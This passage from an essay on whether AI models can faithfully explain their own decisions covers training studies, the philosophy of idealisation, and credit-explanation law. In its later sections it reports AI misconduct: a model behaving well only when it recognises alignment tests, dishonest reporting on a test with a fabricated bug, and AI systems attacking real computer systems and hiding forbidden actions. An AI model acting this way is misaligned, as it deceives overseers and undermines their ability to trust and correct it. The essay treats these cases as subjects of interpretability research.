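2. Write down the result as a sentence stating whether the answer changes and what it changes to.
3. Take a copy of the target and train it to produce this sentence from the question and hint alone.
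4. Test the copy on new questions, and compare it with a different model that had the same training.

They used two other kinds of experiment in the same way. In one, the explainer had to predict how activation patching would change the target's output. In the other, it received a feature from the target's activations and had to describe the inputs that activate that feature.

The table shows how often explainers predicted the result for Qwen3-8B exactly right:

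| Experiment | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Patching an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer did change in about half. Training clearly helped, and it helped Qwen more than Llama.

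The results for features are weaker evidence of privileged access. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a translation between the two models' activations. An explainer seems to do better when its activations are similar to the target's, whether or not the two are the same model.

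This objection doesn't apply to the hints, because both explainers saw only text. But Qwen had another advantage there, because its weights were nearly the same as the target's. It could work out how it would answer without the hint and report that. This kind of self-knowledge would be useful, since it would let a lending model tell an applicant what change would have got her the loan. But the model would be running the case again, so its report would not have to draw on any trace of the original decision.

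Strictly speaking, the training also teaches one model to explain another, because the target stays fixed while its copy changes. The copy may end up behaving differently from the model it has learned to describe.

### Explanations that follow the model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which of the two a trained model describes, its old behaviour or its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to minimise

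*L* = −log *p*(correct explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

averaged over the training examples. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the explanation in the training data, which came from experiments on the original Qwen. KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises that movement.

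The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so for some questions the explanation that was true of the original model was false of the trained one. In these cases, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on how a story was framed, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. If the model had only learned its training data, its explanations should have matched the original model more often. Without the penalty, they did.

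The explanations also reflected changes the researchers deliberately made to the model. While training Qwen to explain its responses to hints, they taught it answers to nonsense questions about made-up things, without explanations. Qwen then predicted how removing the hint would change its answers to those questions with 90.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.8% on nonsense questions it had never seen. A version that had learned to explain hints but not the nonsense answers predicted the other version's behaviour no better than chance.

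Another model's explanations also worked as training data. Llama's correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the questions, but when Qwen was trained entirely on Llama's explanations, it still described its own behaviour correctly 69% of the time, compared with 88% when the training data came from Qwen itself.

Guo and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by patching activations at many layers and positions. The effects on the model's answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both depend on reading the same question, and some positions affect almost anything the model writes. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty. This difference is better evidence than the 0.89 alone that the successful version had come to use some of the same computation for answering and explaining.

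These are the strongest results so far for trained self-explanation, but they are narrow. Each model was trained and tested on one kind of task, and the question pointed out the cue, whereas an applicant who asks why the bank refused her doesn't know which cue to ask about.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to identify, in an ordinary explanation, the factor that influenced their answer. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and can answer "to be helpful" or "to take credit." If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from the first to the second, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

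Each step of the training works like this:

1. The current model answers the question with and without an added word or phrase, and explains its answers.
2. The addition counts as influential if the answer changed.
3. A program checks whether the explanation of the altered question mentions the addition.
4. The model earns a reward of 1 if the addition was influential and mentioned, or neither. Otherwise it earns 0.
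5. The program adjusts the model to make rewarded explanations more likely.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 100 additions change the answer and 100 don't. A model that mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second scores

(80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.6

A model that mentions every addition, or none, scores zero. Training raised the scores of Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B from near zero to up to 0.664 on new questions from the data sets they trained on, and up to 0.691 on other data sets.

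By comparison, ordinary training on correct answers taught models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision, with a correlation above 0.66. But when the same models explained their decisions, they still didn't mention the additions they could identify if asked directly.

### Can a model learn the score instead?

Any score for faithfulness measures only part of it, so a model trained on the score may improve in ways that have little to do with its grounds. It might learn to mention phrases that usually influence language models, or to spot phrases that look inserted. In Cheah and colleagues' method, it could even earn every reward by ignoring all the additions and mentioning none. The correlation guards against that, because it can be high only if some additions matter and others don't.

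Cheah and colleagues looked for two other tricks, writing less to avoid mistaken mentions and copying large parts of the question, and concluded that their models used neither. Those checks can catch crude tricks, but not good guesses about which phrases tend to matter. Their results give some reason for concern, because a general skill of reporting influences should have transferred more easily. Llama trained on randomly inserted words showed some ability to disclose the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Llama trained on opinions didn't transfer to random words, and Qwen didn't transfer in either direction.

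Training a model to explain its decisions can also change them. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work. On a test where the model had to report on work that included a fabricated software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it to ask for a reflection. Removing the directions for ethical words brought the score back up to 0.22. This change was welcome, but it means that an explanation can become true because the model has changed to fit it. Anyone who trains a lending model to explain itself needs to check whether its decisions have changed.

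The objection doesn't rule out training on the measure. It means that the evidence has to come from tests the training didn't include:

| What the model might have learned instead | Held-out test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which cues usually sway language models | Compare it with another model that had the same training, on cases where the two respond differently | Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage over all cases together |
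| To recognise the kind of cue used in training | Use a different kind of cue, including ones nobody inserted | Cheah and colleagues found transfer in only one model and one direction |
| To repeat explanations of its old behaviour | Change its behaviour without giving it new explanations | Guo and colleagues found that the explanations followed |
| To run the case again when asked | Change an internal state during the decision, leave the text alone, and see whether the later explanation follows by more than a matched control | Lindsey showed that reports can follow injected states, but these weren't grounds of a decision |

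A bank could combine several of these tests. It could make two copies of a model already trained to explain decisions based on unrelated cues, then train one to decide loans by income and the other by postcode, without showing either any explanations of those decisions. Both would refuse a southerner who earns 25,000, so an outsider couldn't identify the copies from her application and the two refusals. If the first copy consistently cited income and the second postcode across many such applicants, their explanations would have to depend on something inside the models. The bank could then reward the second copy for not mentioning postcodes in other conversations, and check whether it still cited the applicant's postcode when explaining a refusal.

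## How complete must an explanation be, and for whom?

An explanation can leave out almost all of a model's computation and still give the real grounds of a decision. How much it should include depends on who needs it. A refused applicant may want to know whether to appeal, while an engineer wants to find the step that went wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation can contain falsehoods and still provide understanding. Legislators and courts have reached different decisions about how much of the real process a lender must disclose.

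### Does understanding require truth?

On a factive account, someone understands why something happened only if the explanation they accept is true, at least in its central claims. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig allows for mistakes about minor details. On this view, an engineer who believes that wind brought down a bridge, when corroded bolts did, doesn't understand the collapse, even if her theory is perfectly coherent and convinces everyone who hears it.

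The difficulty for this view is that scientists often explain things with idealisations, which are assumptions they know to be false. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

*PV* = *nRT*

Here *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature above absolute zero, and *R* a constant. The usual derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and never attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. Yet it seems to explain why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure: the molecules hit the walls twice as often.

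Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". They help us understand real gases by drawing attention to something they share with the imaginary one. For Elgin, an assumption is true enough when its distance from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik similarly argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists look for causal patterns in a world too complicated for anyone to grasp whole, so they will always have to misdescribe some of it to make a pattern visible.

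In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens defends the role of truth in understanding. Textbook explanations of the link between a gas's pressure and volume often assume that molecules never collide. Strevens takes this as a way of saying that collisions make no difference to the link, which is true. On this reading, we understand gases through that truth and don't have to believe the false assumption. But Potochnik points out that scientists also ignore factors that do make a difference when they want to focus on another cause.

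The gas law shows how much can depend on where someone applies it. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected it for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

The constants *a* and *b* differ from gas to gas. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (about 27°C), the two laws give these pressures:

| Container | Ideal gas law | With van der Waals's corrections |
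|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar |

Ignoring both the size of the molecules and their attraction to each other is harmless in the large container but overstates the pressure by about a quarter in the small one. Whichever side is right about understanding, anyone who relies on an idealisation needs to know where it stops working.

### Can a false model explain an AI system?

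In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing how it works inside. "Link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing they want to understand, limits what they can learn. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a model that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding. There is no such evidence for a model that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces.

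Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that scientists need to understand a neural network better than they do now if they are to use it to explain why something happens. In any case, Sullivan's argument is about understanding the world. A bank might learn from its lending model that people in new jobs default more often, without knowing why the model refused a particular applicant.

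In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher answers the objection that methods such as LIME produce mere rationalisations because they replace the original model with a simpler one that works in a completely different way. He points out that idealised scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, also misrepresent their targets and still provide real understanding of them. He thinks we should judge LIME's weighted sum by the same standard.

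The comparison is helpful but limited. Physicists know when the gas law fails, whereas people often use LIME without measuring its error. The gas law's derivation also gets an important part of the process right, since moving molecules do cause the pressure, but LIME's weighted sum may match a lending model's outputs for similar applicants without sharing any of the model's steps. Fleisher's defence therefore supports the claim that the output depends on income in a certain way for applicants like this one, but not the claim that the model added up points.

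Andrés Páez would relax the demand for truth further. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that many machine learning models are too complex for anyone to give a strictly true explanation of them, so researchers should ask which approximation best helps particular people understand the model. This makes sense for teaching a loan officer roughly how a system behaves, but usefulness alone can't be the standard for identifying a decision's real grounds. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, users did better at their task with highlighted words that had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

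Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook ask for more than an approximation in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They object that much of explainable AI divides a system into small problems and never shows how the whole works. They argue that to judge whether a system is safe, researchers need to know how its parts are organised, and should study this organisation with the coordinated methods biologists use on living things.

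Critics doubt that such an account exists in a form people could understand. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the behaviour of very complex systems can't be reduced to a short description of their parts. Even if Kästner and Crook are right about safety, a single applicant needs much less. She wants to know what decided her case, and a correct account of the whole model might not include that.

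### One decision at three levels

Several explanations of the same decision can all be true because they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels of explanation in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it follows. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

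Suppose a lending program refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. An applicant earns 2,000 a month, and the repayments would be 900.

| Level | Explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Computational | The program checks whether people can afford the loan, and 900 is more than 40% of 2,000 |
| Algorithmic | It divided 900 by 2,000, got 0.45 and compared this with 0.40 |
| Implementational | Certain transistors in the bank's computer switched on and off in a certain order |

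Another program could multiply 2,000 by 0.4 and compare the resulting 800 with 900. The computational explanation would still be true of this program, but the algorithmic one would be false. The applicant needs only the computational explanation, since either program would approve her at an income of 2,250, but an engineer looking for a rounding error needs the steps that the algorithmic explanation gives.

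A vaguer explanation can be more faithful than a detailed one. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have truthfully explained how it got 95 from 36 and 59 by saying "I added them." Its explanation was wrong because it included carrying the 1, which was not part of the algorithm it used.

Marr's levels fit a trained network less neatly than a program. A programmer chose the 40% rule for a reason, but training adjusts a network's weights only because the change brings its outputs closer to the desired ones. The claim that the network checks whether people can afford the loan therefore needs evidence, because the network may be computing something that only correlates with affordability in the bank's records.

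### When a simplification becomes a rationalisation

Suppose a bank uses a scorecard that starts every applicant at 100 points, and it approves those who keep at least 75. Anna loses 30 points for high repayments and 2 for a short time in her job, which leaves her with 68. Beth loses 20 for high repayments and 10 for her postcode, which leaves her with 70. The bank tells both women it refused them because their repayments were too high.

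| | Score | Without the deduction for repayments | Without the other deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 68 | 98, approve | 70, refuse |
| Beth | 70 | 90, approve | 80, approve |

The explanation is a faithful simplification for Anna. The factor it omits lowered her score but could not have changed the result by itself. Beth's explanation also names a real ground, but it is misleading because it omits the deduction for her postcode, which was just as decisive. She might ask for a smaller loan without learning that she had reason to complain about discrimination.

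A simplification stays faithful if it meets three requirements:

1. The factors it names made a difference, by the route it states.
2. Whatever it omits or gets slightly wrong would not change the answer to the question the person is asking, over the range of cases where they will use it.
3. Whoever produced it worked it out from the process that led to the decision.

An explanation that fails the last requirement is a rationalisation, even if it happens to be correct. Suppose a clerk sees only the application forms and the refusals, and writes "repayments too high" for both women. He is right about Anna by luck, and he would write the same for someone who lost all her points because of her postcode. A bank that can see the whole scorecard can also give a rationalisation, if it picks the reason that sounds best instead of the one that mattered most.

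The second requirement also makes completeness depend on the reader. If Anna asks why the bank refused her, the answer can leave out her time in the job, but that omission makes the answer false if she asks for everything that lowered her score.

### European law

In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a woman a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. If so, she had received a readable account of a calculation that didn't produce the refusal.

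Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how its real assessment reached a different result from the one it had disclosed.

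The ruling therefore requires the actual grounds and an account that an ordinary person can follow. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data a system used and how.

The court also suggests that it might be "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. An auditor can easily check such a statement by running the system again. But this check, like any test of inputs and outputs, doesn't establish what procedure the system followed. A company that gave only this kind of explanation could satisfy the demand for clarity without establishing which principles it had applied.

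The Austrian court's expert proposed giving the woman the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice didn't grant her all of this. It ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. This lets an independent body check the explanation, but the Court didn't specify how.

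Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right, which also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. The official text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

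This wording implies that the explanation must be about the real decision, but it requires less information about the model than the GDPR ruling does. A bank might say that its loan officer refused an applicant mainly because the AI system gave her a high risk score. That explanation gives the system's role and a main element of the decision, but not what raised the score. Courts have not yet decided whether "main elements" includes the model's internal workings.

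The starting date of Article 86 is also open to argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The general date in the amended timetable is 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply later (reproduced in Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). For the uses in Annex III, the later date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

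Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that all provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone began to apply by that day. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that applicants can't use the right to an explanation until December 2027. The literal reading seems stronger, because the legislators listed what they were postponing and left Chapter IX out.

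*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, asks for guidelines that would make companies offer explanations without being asked and let people complain when companies don't.

### American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (15 U.S.C. § 1691(d)) and Regulation B (12 CFR § 1002.9), which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

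Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender must name only factors it really considered and include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the interpretation.

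Choosing the principal reasons takes a method, and the interpretation accepts more than one. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she fell furthest behind become the reasons. Suppose the points look like this:

| Factor | The applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
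|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 40 | 55 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, a refused loan applicant is 15 points behind on income and 10 on debts, so the lender lists income as the first reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 behind on income and 25 on debts, so the lender lists debts first. Both factors lowered her score, and either order describes the scoring accurately. But with a dozen factors, the lender's choice of method could determine which four it tells her about. Neither method checks whether a better result on one factor would have reversed the refusal.

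| Rule | Does it require the actual grounds? | Does it require an intelligible account? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it | Yes, including the procedure | Yes, concise and in plain language |
| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication, for the main elements of the decision | Yes, "clear and meaningful" |
| Regulation B | Yes for the factors, no for the steps | Partly, since the reasons must be specific but the lender needn't explain them |

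None of these rules prescribes an experiment for finding the grounds. A lender that uses a scorecard can read off the points. A lender that uses a neural network has to choose a method, and could rely on attribution scores in good faith, comply with the rules, and still report the wrong factors.

### Full reverse engineering or useful results?

Researchers similarly disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. The most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability was to reverse-engineer a network completely, like recovering readable source code from a finished program. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up this aim. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version "probably dead".

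The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a proxy task, an objective test where success would be real evidence of progress. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and develops new ones only when those fail.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers took its activations and subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know in detail how Sonnet recognises a test. The result is evidence that the direction affected Sonnet's behaviour across many tests, but it doesn't identify the grounds of any single response.

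Their other argument comes from their own failures. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse features, and judged its progress by how accurately a small number of active features could rebuild an activation. It found better designs by this measure but learned little about whether the features were useful. It finally tested the prediction that a classifier built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it largely wrong.

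Nanda and colleagues don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. Some critics think they still concede too much. A commenter on the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that a demand for results within ten years would have steered them away. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken". It describes a hybrid in which researchers keep the field's tools, such as probes and activation oracles, but judge them by a chosen measure of results.

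Full understanding may also be closer than the pragmatists think. Many researchers turned to sparse features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread its evidence. He and others had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an image model, but ordinary improvements to the model's design made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

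Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units he examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks that when a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, it is usually because related responses developed from its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

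Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations get. If he is right, researchers could test claims about a decision's grounds on the network's own parts, without first building a replacement and allowing for its errors. But even if they knew what each neuron responds to, they would still need to find out which neurons decided a case. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs. Testingthewaters also notes that the field set out partly to anticipate problems in unforeseen situations. A label that fits a neuron on familiar text might not fit in those situations.

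Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions of what models do at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

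Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Investigators therefore need to explain the grounds of a single decision, and can leave most of the network unexplained. But if they accept a useful explanation that names the wrong cause, the model may do the same thing again.
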